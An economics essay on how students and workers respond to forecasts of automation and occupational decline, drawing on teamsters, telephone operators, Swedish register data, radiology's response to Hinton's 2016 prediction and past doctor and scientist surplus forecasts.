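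Entrants are still worse off on average than they would have been in a safe occupation, with discounted career earnings nearly 4 percent lower. They earn 3 percent more if the shock comes after they retire, but 20 percent less if it comes when they are old but still working. The rent compensates only the person who is just willing to enter, and people who mind the work more have already chosen other occupations.

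The young and old columns are equal in the threat stage, so the workforce has not aged. It ages only if some people can change occupation in mid-career. An older worker who can move has only the current period to consider, so she enters whenever today's pay is higher than her dislike of the work. A young worker also has to consider the next period, so the same pay attracts fewer young people. If half of all workers can change occupation when they become old, the threat stage of the example has 0.541 young workers and 0.552 older ones. Pay rises only to 0.563, because the newcomers compete for the rent.

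Cavounidis and colleagues prove that, with enough mobility, an occupation can have more older workers while it is under threat than it had before. In the example, this happens when nine in ten workers can move, though the difference is tiny. If everyone could move at any time, nobody could get stuck, and the rent would disappear.

The model assumes that workers care only about average pay. Cavounidis and colleagues note that risk aversion would make the threat a stronger deterrent. The model also assumes that the hazard is constant and known to everyone, and that young and old workers are equally productive and can do each other's jobs. That last assumption is questionable for AI that does a junior's tasks while making a senior's work more valuable.

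### High pay as a sign of fear

A student who sees pay rising in an occupation will usually assume that employers want more workers. In a threatened occupation, pay may be rising because other people are afraid to enter. If she took the example's pay of 0.572 as permanent, she would overestimate her expected career earnings by about 7 percent. She would enter by mistake if her dislike of the work were between 0.535 and 0.572.

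She can make this mistake only because most other people avoid it. If they all ignored the threat, employment would stay at 1.111 and pay at 0.556, so no one could detect the danger from pay.

Employment can help show whether an occupation's pay is rising because of strong demand, which usually raises employment too, or because workers fear decline, which lowers it. But stricter licensing or a wave of retirements would also raise pay while the occupation shrinks. Cavounidis and colleagues suggest that the age of the people an occupation attracts may be a better indicator of what workers believe. Older people who move into an occupation that young people avoid are behaving as if they expect its pay to last just long enough for them to reach retirement.

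Fear of automation also makes it harder to measure what automation did to an occupation. In the example, a researcher who starts the comparison in the threat stage would find that pay fell by 0.239 and employment by 0.402. Starting before anyone saw the threat, the researcher would find falls of 0.222 and 0.444. The later starting point therefore overstates the damage to pay and understates the damage to employment.

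After finding the pattern of fear among teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons before motor trucks, Cavounidis and colleagues looked for it in recent American data. They chose 152 occupations that had grown between 2005 and 2013 and had not shrunk by more than about 18 percent by 2019, so automation had probably not yet hit them hard. They compared changes in these occupations with the probabilities of computerisation from *The Future of Employment*. Between 2005 and 2019, employment in an occupation with a probability of 100 percent grew about 2 percent a year more slowly than in one with a probability of zero. Weekly earnings rose about 0.2 percent a year faster, and the average age of the workforce rose by an extra 20 days a year.

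The slower growth and the ageing are more convincing than the rise in pay. In data on individual workers, adjusting for age, education and other characteristics cut the pay difference for the whole period by more than half and left it statistically insignificant. The adjustment barely changed the difference for the years after 2013. But the occupations with high probabilities of automation were mostly low-paid, and American pay rose fastest at the bottom in the late 2010s for reasons that had little to do with fear of automation.

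### Which observations would reveal over- or underreaction

If fewer people entered an occupation before it lost any jobs, that would be evidence against the cobweb model, but it would not show that people had overreacted. In the obsolescence-rent model, some people stay away even though everyone knows the true hazard.

Young people would overreact only if they believed the hazard was higher than the evidence supports. If everyone in the version without mobility thinks the hazard is 0.6 when it is really 0.3, employment falls by 8 percent instead of 4 in the threat stage, and pay rises to 0.591. A young person who knew the true hazard could expect pay to average 0.551 over a career, so anyone whose dislike of the work is between 0.512 and 0.551 stays out by mistake. If people underestimate the hazard, pay rises too little and too many enter.

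Pay and employment alone cannot distinguish these cases from correct beliefs, because pay would be 0.591 whether a fear of 0.6 was justified or exaggerated. A researcher would also need an independent estimate of the hazard, or the later earnings of entrants to a wide range of threatened occupations, including those that collapsed. If the entrants earned much more on average than similar people who stayed out, and the difference more than made up for less pleasant work, the fear was probably excessive.

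A further difficulty is that an occupation losing young workers and keeping older ones looks much like one in the threat stage, and current data on AI show this pattern. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found in American payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in AI-exposed occupations while that of experienced workers held steady. In an update with data to June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) estimate that young workers' employment in these occupations is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as young people's employment in less exposed work.

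But employers could produce the same pattern by hiring fewer juniors. Fortune (2026) reported a study by J. Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, which found that the pay premium for experience is rising in AI-exposed occupations. Davis attributes this to AI making experienced workers more productive while competing with beginners, whose knowledge comes mostly from books and courses. Average pay could then rise while employment fell and the workforce aged, even if no students had been deterred from entering the occupation.

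Starting pay helps show whether young people are avoiding an occupation or employers are hiring fewer of them. If young people were staying away out of fear, employers would have to pay the remaining applicants more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that the adjustment had come mainly through employment, with little change in pay, so there is little sign yet of an obsolescence rent for beginners. This suggests that employers are hiring less, although they may be slow to change starting salaries. The number of applicants per junior vacancy would be a more direct test, because it should fall if students are avoiding the occupation and rise if employers have cut junior hiring.

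## Occupations that declined: who left, who stayed and what it cost

Applicant counts would show whether students are avoiding AI-exposed work, but we won't know for decades what becomes of those who enter it anyway. Some earlier declines are well documented because governments kept records on the same people for years afterwards. The fullest records cover American teamsters, American telephone operators, and Swedes whose occupations shrank after 1985.

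### Teamsters and the motor truck

In 1895, Thomas Edison said it was "only a question of time" before motors would run the carriages and trucks of every larger city. He was right, but a young man who became a teamster that year, hauling freight with horses, could have done that work for about 25 years before demand collapsed.

Cavounidis and colleagues date the threat by what people at the time could see and read. *Scientific American* published about six articles on recognisable motor trucks between 1901 and 1910, and over 90 in the following decade. A 1913 article included a calculation that horses could still haul a load further for a dollar than a petrol truck of the same size, though not as far as an electric one. In 1915 a Boston newspaper was still discussing a mixed system of horses and motors. The First World War then showed how useful trucks were, factories expanded to supply the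 armies, and the military sold surplus trucks to civilians. In 1918 *Scientific American* judged that the war had sped up adoption "perhaps by twenty years".

On this evidence, the threat began around 1910 and the shock arrived around 1919. Census counts and truck registrations fit those dates.

| Year | Teamsters | Share of employed men | Registered trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 407,747 | 1.75% | very few |
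| 1910 | 421,983 | 1.38% | about 10,000 |
| 1920 | 350,657 | 1.07% | just over 1 million |
| 1930 | 177,815 | 0.47% | about 3.5 million (1929) |

The number of teamsters fell by 17 percent in the 1910s and by 49 percent in the 1920s. The size of the earlier fall depends on who counts as a teamster, and the official census report shows a fall of only 5 percent in the 1910s. Cavounidis and colleagues got the larger figure by going back to the job descriptions people gave the census takers, adding groups such as store deliverymen, and removing anyone whose description mentioned trucks or motors. A million trucks were on the road by 1920, so some of the early decline probably happened because trucks had already replaced teamsters, not because workers feared they would.

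Work for carriage and hack drivers declined about ten years before work for teamsters, who hauled freight, because cars spread before trucks did. The number of carriage and hack drivers fell from 35,000 to 10,000 between 1910 and 1920. Some became teamsters, and they were disproportionately older.

To find out who reacted to the threat, Cavounidis and colleagues linked men's records from one census to the next. For each age, they calculated the share of men in other occupations who had become teamsters ten years later, and the share of teamsters who were still teamsters, among those still working. They divided both shares by the same shares for 1900 to 1910, when trucks were rare.

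Men who were 30 in 1920 had become teamsters at about 66 percent of the earlier rate, and teamsters of that age had stayed in the occupation at about 80 percent of the earlier rate. Among the oldest men, both figures were above 100 percent. In the 1920s, men of every age entered and stayed at lower rates than in the earlier period, and the proportional drop was generally largest among the young.

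An occupation's workforce can age even if no one is worried about its future. If employers need fewer people, the young go elsewhere and older workers stay because their skills are worth little in other jobs. That would explain why old teamsters stayed, but not why old men from other occupations joined them. Older men also weren't just becoming more attached to manual work in general. Among labourers, the largest group moving into and out of teamster jobs, entry and exit rates changed by similar amounts at most ages, with only a slight shift towards older entrants in the 1910s.

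The evidence on pay is weaker. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded union pay scales for teamsters driving two-horse wagons in Boston, Chicago, New York, St. Louis and San Francisco from 1913 to 1931. Relative to pay in other trades, teamsters' pay was 8.1 percent higher in 1919 than in 1913–16, then fell 19.8 percent in a year. The theory of obsolescence rents predicts this pattern. But there are no usable figures for 1901 to 1912, so nobody can check whether pay rose when the threat first appeared. The recorded increase began only in 1917, the year the United States entered World War I.

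Cavounidis and colleagues considered whether wartime freight had raised teamsters' pay. Rail tonnage was flat from 1916 to 1920 except for a dip in 1919. This is evidence against a general freight boom, though rail tonnage is an indirect measure of local haulage.

They also considered the teamsters' union. In 1920 its membership was less than 30 percent of the number of teamsters, and its president argued in 1915 that many employers were already paying as much as they could afford. Leaving out Chicago, where the unions were most militant and corrupt, does not change the result. But the figures cover only union rates, and most teamsters' pay could have moved differently.

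Younger teamsters who left were more likely to move to the new technology. In the 1920s, 13 percent of leavers aged 26 to 35 became truck or tractor drivers, compared with 5 percent of those aged 56 to 65. A quarter of the older group became labourers and 19 percent became farmers, although farming was also declining.

It is unclear whether young men reacted too much or too little. Entry fell by about a third when the collapse was up to ten years away, and nobody in 1913 could have known that a war would bring it forward. A man who entered at 20 in 1910 probably did not lose much, because he got most of a decade's work from a job that needed little formal training. A student with four years of tuition to recover would have had more reason to stay away.

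### Occupations rated at risk, and today's truck drivers

Cavounidis and colleagues also tested whether Frey and Osborne's 2013 probabilities of automation predicted changes in employment. Between 2013 and 2019, employment in an occupation with a probability of 100 percent fell by about 18 percent relative to one with a probability of zero. The gap was about 20 percent among the 171 occupations that had been growing before 2013, so the scores predicted more than the continuation of existing trends. For someone choosing a career in 2013, they were a fair guide to which occupations would grow more slowly. But the relative decline was about 3 percent a year, far less than the elimination that "computerisation" suggests.

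Slower employment growth could mean that automation had already begun or that workers were staying away because they expected it. Pay grew faster in the at-risk occupations, which suggests that workers were staying away, because pay should have fallen if employers needed fewer people. The difference was about 0.7 percent a year from 2013 to 2019, after the scores came out, and 0.2 percent a year over the whole period from 2005.

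Among people who stayed in the same occupation from one year to the next, pay growth also picked up more in the at-risk occupations, by about 0.25 percentage points a year. This suggests that average pay did not rise only because the weakest workers had left. The pay-growth estimate for the years after 2013 is similar but not statistically significant.

The evidence on truck drivers is mixed. Cavounidis and colleagues compared the rates at which people entered and stayed in trucking in 2015–18 with those in 2005–06, using occupations such as cooks, construction managers and production supervisors as a benchmark. Men aged 30 to 45 became much less likely to enter trucking, while older men became more likely to enter, except those close to retirement. Drivers aged 46 to 56 became more likely to stay.

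But entry among men under 30 had changed about as much as in the benchmark occupations. This fits the theory poorly, because the youngest have the most years to lose. One possible reason is that a man of 25 can drive for ten years and still start another career. Cavounidis and colleagues do not report results for truckers' pay and employment, because the results differ between data sources.

Self-driving trucks seem to have been "five years away" for a decade, and drivers appear to think only the youngest of them need to worry. Their view is a biased guide, because people who expected self-driving trucks soon would have chosen other work.

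Politics also affects when drivers lose their jobs, as it did a century ago, when trucks needed better roads and local governments had to pay for them. The Washington Examiner's *Keep on trucking* describes autonomous vehicle laws that vary by state and almost no federal rules. The Teamsters union is pressing state legislatures to require a human driver on board. According to Reason's *The Teamsters Want To Keep Transportation Costs Higher* (2025), an opinion piece hostile to the union, the self-driving truck company Aurora has rejected that demand. Drivers in some states could therefore keep their jobs years longer than drivers in others.

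### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

Telephone operators lost their jobs one city at a time, which makes the effect of automation easier to isolate. In 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operating a switchboard was among the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next twenty years, telephone companies installed mechanical switching in exchanges serving more than half the country, so callers could dial for themselves.

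In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) dated the change in 261 cities of up to 100,000 people and compared them with about 2,600 similar-sized cities that had not changed by 1940. Larger cities generally changed first, but some of the timing was close to accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not change until March 1939. An 18-year-old who started at the switchboard in 1924 could have kept the job for almost fifteen years in Lowell but only for months in Lawrence.

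After a city changed over, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. To learn what happened to the women already in the job, Feigenbaum and Gross tracked them through marriages and name changes using family trees built by users of a genealogy website. They compared operators in the affected cities with operators elsewhere and with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods.

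Ten years later, women who had been operators in the affected cities were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than those from other cities, a drop of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Among women of all ages who still had jobs, those from affected cities were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less. Censuses before 1940 didn't ask about income, so this figure is based on each occupation's typical pay in 1940 and misses any loss of pay within an occupation.

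A government survey at the time covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 had found work elsewhere and 27 had done neither. Many of those with jobs had spent time unemployed and were earning less than before.

The next generation of young women was about as likely to have a job as the previous one, and did not stay in school longer. For every 1,000 who worked, there were 15 fewer telephone operators, about 8 more waitresses, 5 more typists or secretaries and 1 more beautician. The new mix of occupations paid about 1 percent less on average, and 2 percent less for women under 21.

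The best estimate is that employment did not change, but the margin of error is wide enough that Feigenbaum and Gross cannot quite rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. They also found that other employers replaced fewer of the lost jobs in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had left demand weak.

The remaining operators grew older, as the teamsters had. Women aged 16 to 25 made up almost 70 percent of operators in the telephone industry in 1920 and 28 percent in 1940. The more likely cause here is that companies stopped hiring beginners. The industry still had more operators in 1940 (about 153,000) than in 1920 (about 135,000), because the telephone network had grown so much. For the country as a whole, a forecast that machines would replace operators therefore looked wrong for twenty years, although it was right in each city that changed over.

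### What decline costs over a career

Unlike the two American studies, *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) follows people's actual earnings through a whole career. It uses official records up to 2013 for Swedes who were aged 25 to 36 in 1985.

Workers in declining occupations differ from other workers in ways that would affect their pay anyway, which is the main difficulty in measuring what the decline cost them. Swedish employment figures also partly reflect workers' own decisions to leave, so Edin and colleagues used American data to identify declining occupations. They compared the 1986–87 and 2018–19 editions of the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, a US government careers guide, and counted an occupation as declining if its American employment had shrunk by more than 25 percent. These occupations included typists, telephone operators, welders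 and butchers. The researchers then matched the American job titles to about 1,100 Swedish ones. In 1985, 13 percent of Swedish employees worked in an occupation that later declined.

The *Handbook* also printed a forecast for each occupation, from "declining" to "increasing faster than average". Edin and colleagues compared Swedes whose occupations had the same forecast in 1986, to focus on declines that a well-informed person would not have foreseen.

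Compared with workers of the same sex, age, education, region and starting pay, people in declining occupations earned about 5 percent less in total over the next 28 years and worked about six months less. Also accounting for the forecasts and the type of occupation and industry reduces the losses to about 2 percent of earnings and two months of work. The losses are smaller partly because this stricter comparison involves milder declines. Employment in the declining occupations ended up about a fifth lower than in other occupations, rather than roughly a third lower as in the first comparison.

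A loss of 2 to 5 percent amounts to between one and two years of starting pay. This is probably an overestimate, because it measures how far these workers fell behind others, most of whom gained from the same technological progress.

Losses were much larger than average for workers who were in the bottom third of their occupation by pay in 1985, who lost 8 to 11 percent of their earnings and more than a year of work. Losses were also larger during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s. Unemployment accounts for about a third of the lost working time and government retraining for just under a tenth.

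A student who assumes her degree will lose its value overnight is assuming something much worse than what happened to most of these Swedes. Their occupations shrank slowly, and people moved to other ones. Only 29 percent of the whole sample was still in the same occupation after 28 years, and occupational decline reduced the share who stayed by 5 to 14 percentage points, depending on the comparison. The stricter comparison shows no loss of earnings for the first five to ten years.

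The study leaves out two groups who matter to a student. Everyone in it had already trained and found work by 1985, so it does not cover people who trained for a declining occupation and never found work in it. It also cannot measure what people gave up by avoiding an occupation they expected to decline.

In a model that Edin and colleagues use to interpret their results, workers who enter an occupation knowing it will decline lose more on average than workers whom the decline surprises. Some people who know about the decline in advance avoid the occupation. Those who enter anyway tend to be the people with the most to lose by moving, so they stay as it declines. Researchers who looked only at these entrants could wrongly conclude that warning them had done harm.

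### Who can leave, and whether leaving helps

Ek (2025), in *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline*, asked which workers have other occupations they could move to. He studied Swedish men in routine occupations, such as machine operator and office clerk, which made up a shrinking share of employment after 2001. He used a machine-learning model to predict which occupations each man might be in, based on his education, age, region, experience in 14 industries and scores on the ability and personality tests that Sweden gave to conscripts.

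Suppose ρ is the predicted probability that a man works in a non-routine occupation other than his own. Ek's index of specialisation is

specialisation = −ln(ρ) / (1 − ρ)

He scores 1.4 if half of the men like him do such work (ρ = 0.5) and 3.2 if only one in twenty does. Under Ek's assumptions about how people choose jobs, the index equals the average wellbeing such a man would lose by leaving for his best alternative.

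Ek studied a group of men between 1997 and 2001 and again ten to twelve years later. By then, almost half of the least specialised routine workers had moved to non-routine occupations, and their wages had grown about as fast as those of similar men who had started in non-routine work. The most specialised fifth mostly stayed. Their wages grew by about 4 log points less than those of specialists in non-routine jobs, but they were no less likely to be employed.

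Specialisation in routine work was highest among men with a manufacturing education and men with only basic general schooling, so the most specialised men had not necessarily spent years training for one job. Specialisation was lower among men with more education or higher test scores. A course with "general" in its title may therefore not protect a student unless employers in other fields want what it teaches.

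Much of the effect also reflects age and long experience in one industry. When Ek lets these two factors affect routine and non-routine workers differently, the estimated penalty for specialists roughly halves and is no longer statistically significant. The study covers only men, and its main results are for low- and middle-skilled jobs. The pattern holds when Ek adds higher-skilled occupations, but only one of those counts as routine, so the results provide little evidence about graduates whose own occupation declines.

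Edin and colleagues found no evidence that Swedes who stayed in a declining occupation ended up significantly worse off than those who left. They attribute this to the mix of people who leave, which includes both able workers who move by choice and low-paid workers who have lost their jobs.

Forecasts that an occupation would decline apparently did not prompt workers to leave it in large numbers. *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, by Song, Brand and colleagues, followed Americans in AI-exposed occupations from one year to the next between 2018 and 2024. It used official ten-year forecasts to class occupations as growing, stable or declining. About 10.1 percent of workers changed occupation each year in both declining and stable occupations, compared with 9.5 percent in growing ones.

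Among people who left a declining occupation, 38 percent entered another declining one and about 28 percent entered a growing one. Song and colleagues say that these leavers are 5.2 times more likely to enter a declining occupation than a growing one, but that figure is a ratio of two odds ratios, not of the shares. Both odds ratios compare these leavers with people leaving stable occupations, in a model that adjusts for the size of each destination.

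Song and colleagues estimate that 43 percent of workers who left a declining occupation for a growing one moved up, compared with 30 percent of those who went to another declining occupation. The estimates are for white workers aged 35 to 56 with a high-school education. Workers count as moving up if their new occupation's median pay is at least 5 percent higher than their old one's, even if their own pay fell.

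The study's link to AI is also weak, because most of its data predate the wide use of language models and it has no comparison group of occupations with low AI exposure. It shows that many people leave one declining occupation for another, which would matter a lot if AI made more occupations decline.

### If AI moves faster or hits many occupations at once

Edin and colleagues warn that future declines could cost workers more than past ones did. The declines they studied were gradual and mostly spared the most skilled occupations, where people have invested more in training and have more to lose.

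Whether an occupation can shrink without layoffs depends on how fast it shrinks. An occupation that halves over 28 years shrinks by about 2.4 percent a year. If about 10 percent of workers change occupation every year anyway, as in the American data, employers can shrink it that much by not replacing some of the people who leave. If they stopped hiring altogether, the occupation would halve in less than seven years without layoffs. An occupation that halved in three years would shrink by about 21 percent a year, so employers would have to dismiss people.

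The seven-year case would look mild in a study like the Swedish one, because most people already in the occupation would keep their jobs or leave by choice. The harm would fall on students and recent graduates, who would find no openings. Their chances of recovering would depend on whether other employers were hiring. The young women who could no longer become telephone operators found other work because offices and restaurants were hiring, and operator jobs had been only about 2 percent of employment for their age group.

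If AI reduces hiring in many occupations at once, fewer people will have a good alternative. In Ek's terms, a man with a ρ of 0.5 is a generalist because half of the men like him work in occupations that the shock does not affect. If the same technology also affects four-fifths of that work, his ρ falls to 0.1 and his index rises from 1.4 to 2.6, although his skills have not changed. Turnover would probably fall too, because people rarely leave a job when nobody else is hiring. An occupation could then shrink quickly only through layoffs.

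Past declines therefore give a reasonable idea of what workers would lose if AI took over one occupation at a time, over decades. The closest evidence for a faster or broader change comes from the Swedes during recessions and the telephone operators' successors in cities hit by the Depression. Losses were larger in both cases, but even then the technology itself had replaced only a small part of the available work.

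## Forecasts that misdirected students

Young men who avoided wagon driving after 1910 were acting on a correct forecast, but later students have had to weigh forecasts that turned out to be wrong. Experts warned would-be radiologists and anaesthesiologists that there would be too little work for them, and the US government warned that the country would have too few scientists.

### Radiology

On 24 November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural network research, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that in five years deep learning would do better than radiologists (Kawthalkar, *Should I have become a radiologist?*). According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), he allowed ten years at most, a period that ended last month.

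The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the talk, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the task of diagnosis from his advice to stop training people. Hinton was an expert on the prediction, but the advice also depended on hospitals, regulators and the demand for scans, about which he knew much less.

The five-year forecast would have worried anyone who believed it. An American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school, so a student who chose the specialty in early 2017 would have qualified in 2022, just after the predicted date. But in 2013 Frey and Osborne had given physicians and surgeons, whom they treated as a single occupation, a 0.4 percent probability of automation.

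Some medical students said in surveys that AI had put them off radiology. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* reports a survey of 101 medical students in São Paulo. Of the 26 who had ever considered radiology, 11 had dropped the idea because of AI and 7 for other reasons. Nearly two-thirds of all respondents said they knew little about AI. *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* reports a survey of 281 students, of whom about 10 percent said they would change their choice of specialty because of AI and a further 34 percent said they might. Students interested in radiology were the most hesitant.

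More recent respondents are calmer. RT Medical, a company that writes about radiology software, describes a survey of 401 Canadian students and residents in which only 2.5 percent called AI "extremely influential" in their decision about radiology. The survey included people who had already chosen a specialty, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

Students' choices are easier to check in the United States, where the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) assigns new doctors to training places each March. The table combines diagnostic radiology with interventional radiology, in which doctors use scans to guide procedures. Its figures come from the NRMP's *Results and Data 2016 Main Residency Match* (2016), *Advance Data Tables 2021 Main Residency Match* (2021) and *Results and Data 2026 Main Residency Match* (2026). In the table, "US seniors" are final-year students at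 American MD-granting schools.

| Match year | Radiology places | Places filled | US seniors entering | Share of all US seniors in the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (before the remark) | 1,147 | 1,102 | 768 | 4.2% |
| 2017 | 1,177 | 1,155 | 845 | 4.6% |
| 2018 | 1,202 | 1,197 | 887 | 4.7% |
| 2019 | 1,238 | 1,222 | 869 | 4.6% |
| 2020 | 1,269 | 1,231 | 829 | 4.3% |
| 2021 | 1,270 | 1,252 | 868 | 4.4% |
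| 2026 | 1,477 | 1,442 | 999 | 4.8% |

Diagnostic radiology places fell by 80 between 2016 and 2017, but not in response to Hinton. Interventional radiology was becoming a separate training route at the time, and its places rose from 14 to 124.

The nearest thing to a Hinton effect is the dip between 2018 and 2020, when the number of US seniors entering radiology fell by 58. Applications also dipped around then. *Diversity in radiology* reports an average of just under 2,400 applicants a year to diagnostic programmes from 2017 to 2021, with a low of 2,274 in 2019 and a peak of 2,577 in 2021. The low was about 5 percent below the average and the dip was gone within two years, so the effect was far smaller than the São Paulo answers would suggest.

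Interest in radiology doesn't seem to have fallen, which filled places alone wouldn't show, since programmes could have gone further down their lists. Most diagnostic radiologists enter through second-year places, and 1,360 people applied for those in 2016, 1,657 in 2021 and 1,741 in 2026. Starting from 2016 makes the growth look stronger, however, because the specialty was recovering from an earlier slump. Diagnostic programmes had filled only 86 percent of their second-year places in 2015, before Hinton spoke, and the recovery might have been faster without his remark.

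Figures in AuntMinnie (2026) show that radiology programmes added places every year from 2022 to 2025 and filled at least 98 percent of them. Demand shows small signs of cooling. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) and *Match Day 2026* (2026) both report that the number of applicants fell while places increased. Programmes left 35 places empty in 2026, compared with two in 2023. This may have nothing to do with AI, and applicants still outnumber places.

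Few people changed course, though recollections of the mood differ. Kawthalkar, a third-year radiology trainee in 2016, recalls that not many colleagues took AI seriously, while a radiologist quoted in CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* remembers anxiety in the field. Both could be right, since a trainee who had already spent years on the specialty had much more to lose by leaving than a student had by choosing something else.

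### What happened to radiologists' work

Demand for radiologists grew. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* put their average pay at $520,000 in 2025, over 48 percent more than in 2015, with vacancy rates at a record high. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the 2025 average at $571,000. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55 percent since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

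The forecast was much more accurate about reading images. By 2017 a model called CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies now sell models that beat radiologists on benchmark tests for hundreds of diseases, and some also draft reports or move urgent scans to the front of the queue. US regulators have cleared more than 700 radiology models. Yet according to a 2024 estimate, only 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all, and in a 2025 survey just 19 percent of those trying it reported a high degree of success.

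Works in Progress attributes the gap partly to the models' limits outside the benchmark. Most models answer one question about one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them for a day's work. A model's accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply its training data. By 2010 clinicians were using an earlier kind of detection software on about 74 percent of American mammograms, although a study of 430,000 mammograms had found that clinics with the software performed 20 percent more biopsies and discovered no more cancers.

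The legal obstacles would remain even if the software improved. American regulators require much stronger evidence for a model that works without a doctor than for one that assists a doctor, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed.

Radiologists also do work other than interpreting images, which took 36 percent of their time in a 2012 study of three hospitals cited by Works in Progress. One reader objected that the other 64 percent includes meals, teaching and interventional procedures. For a radiologist who neither teaches nor performs procedures, the share of working time open to automation could be well over half.

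In the past, faster reading of scans also led to more scans being read. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year. The hospital laid nobody off. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60 percent from 2000 to 2008. A student in 2016 could have looked up this history, which was a good reason to doubt that faster reading would mean fewer radiologists.

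Hinton was wrong about when AI would replace radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in May 2025 he said he had been speaking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Whether he was right about the direction is still unsettled. Most of the evidence from hospitals concerns single-purpose software and is a poor guide to what the general models of late 2026 could do with a scan and a patient's whole record.

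The advice to stop training radiologists was a mistake even if they later lose most of their work. A student who ignored it in 2017 has now earned a radiologist's pay for about four years, and each year that programmes followed the advice would have left American hospitals short of roughly 1,200 new radiologists.

Hinton's forecast mainly hurt students who would have liked radiology but chose something else, and they probably lost less than a would-be programmer who turns away from computing. American medical students pick a specialty near the end of a degree that is useful in all of them, so a student who liked two specialties equally could avoid the threatened one and lose almost nothing. For that student, acting on the forecast was not an overreaction, although it turned out to be unnecessary. The forecast also hurt employers, because even a small loss of recruits matters when vacancies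 are at a record high.

### Anaesthesiology and other feared surpluses

The warning to anaesthesiologists in the mid-1990s was based on economics, not automation. Health insurers were trying to cut spending on specialists, and hospitals could give more of the work to nurse anaesthetists, who cost less. In 1994 a workforce study for the American Society of Anesthesiologists warned of a surplus, and in March 1995 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on its front page that newly trained anaesthesiologists were having trouble finding jobs.

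Students reacted to this forecast much more strongly than they later did to Hinton's. The number of American graduates entering anaesthesiology fell by more than half within a few years. Training programmes shrank or filled the empty places with doctors trained abroad. But surgery kept growing, and by about 2000, hospitals had too few anaesthesiologists and were competing for them with higher pay.

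The students who stayed away missed out on a well-paid career, while those who entered when few others did fared very well. The resulting shortage harmed patients and hospitals.

That forecast was not necessarily wrong, because it described what would happen if training continued at the old rate, and the rate fell. A forecast of surplus can prevent the surplus if enough students believe it and stay away. Here, either too many believed it, or they all acted at once without seeing how many others were doing the same. A forecast that a machine will replace the work is different, because students do not prevent automation by avoiding the field.

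The specialty did recover. In 2016 programmes offered 1,608 first- and second-year places and filled 94 percent of them. In 2026 they offered 2,171 and filled every one.

Two other specialties have since gone through something similar, and NRMP has detailed figures for both. In the 2010s, radiation oncologists, who treat cancer with radiation, began to worry that they were training more people than there were jobs for. *Residency Match Trends, Racial Disparity, and Matching Amid a Pandemic* (Vassantachart, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the number of applicants who preferred the specialty fell from 223 in 2017 to 155 in 2020, when there were only 0.82 applicants per place. The number of US seniors entering the specialty fell from 180 in 2017 to 101 in 2021, then rose to 136 by 2026. The decline was due partly to fear of a surplus and partly to a qualifying exam that unusually many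 trainees failed in 2018.

Emergency medicine also struggled to fill its training places in 2022, soon after a workforce study had forecast a surplus of emergency physicians by 2030. Programmes left 219 first-year places unfilled that year, up from 14 in 2021. Radiology Business' *‘Record’ 2022 Match Day, with applicants showing strong interest in radiology* (2022) quotes NRMP's suggestion that students might be reacting to projections about jobs. In 2026, 140 places went unfilled. US seniors took a fifth fewer places that year than in 2021, while graduates of osteopathic schools, which also train fully licensed doctors, took many more. Whether the osteopathic graduates chose well will depend on how many emergency physicians the country needs in the 2030s.

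### The scientist shortage that did not come

In the late 1980s the policy office of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, forecast a cumulative "shortfall" of 675,000 scientists and engineers over about two decades. Readers understandably mistook this for a forecast of 675,000 unfilled jobs.

The calculation started from the number of 22-year-olds, which was about to fall because birth rates had been low in the 1970s. The analysts assumed that a roughly constant share of them, about one in twenty, would earn a degree in natural science or engineering. They then compared each year's expected degrees with the mid-1980s average and added up the differences. For example, if the average was 200,000 degrees and a later year was expected to produce 170,000, that year added 30,000 to the shortfall. The analysts did not estimate how many scientists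 employers would want. Their supply estimate was also weak, because a larger share of young people could choose science and foreign scientists could move to the United States.

American universities awarded about 23,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 1990 and about 26,500 in 1995. By then the Cold War had ended, defence research had shrunk, and many new PhDs in physics and mathematics could not find permanent posts. A congressional subcommittee investigated the forecast in 1992 and heard severe criticism of its method.

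The number of students the forecast drew in is harder to estimate. Many who graduated by 1995 had started before the forecast was well known, and much of the growth came from foreign students, who had other reasons to enrol. PhD enrolment also follows the supply of funded places, as Blume-Kohout and Clack found in biomedicine. NSF officials used the predicted shortfall to argue for larger budgets, so the forecast may have affected enrolment mainly by increasing the number of funded places, even if students never read it.

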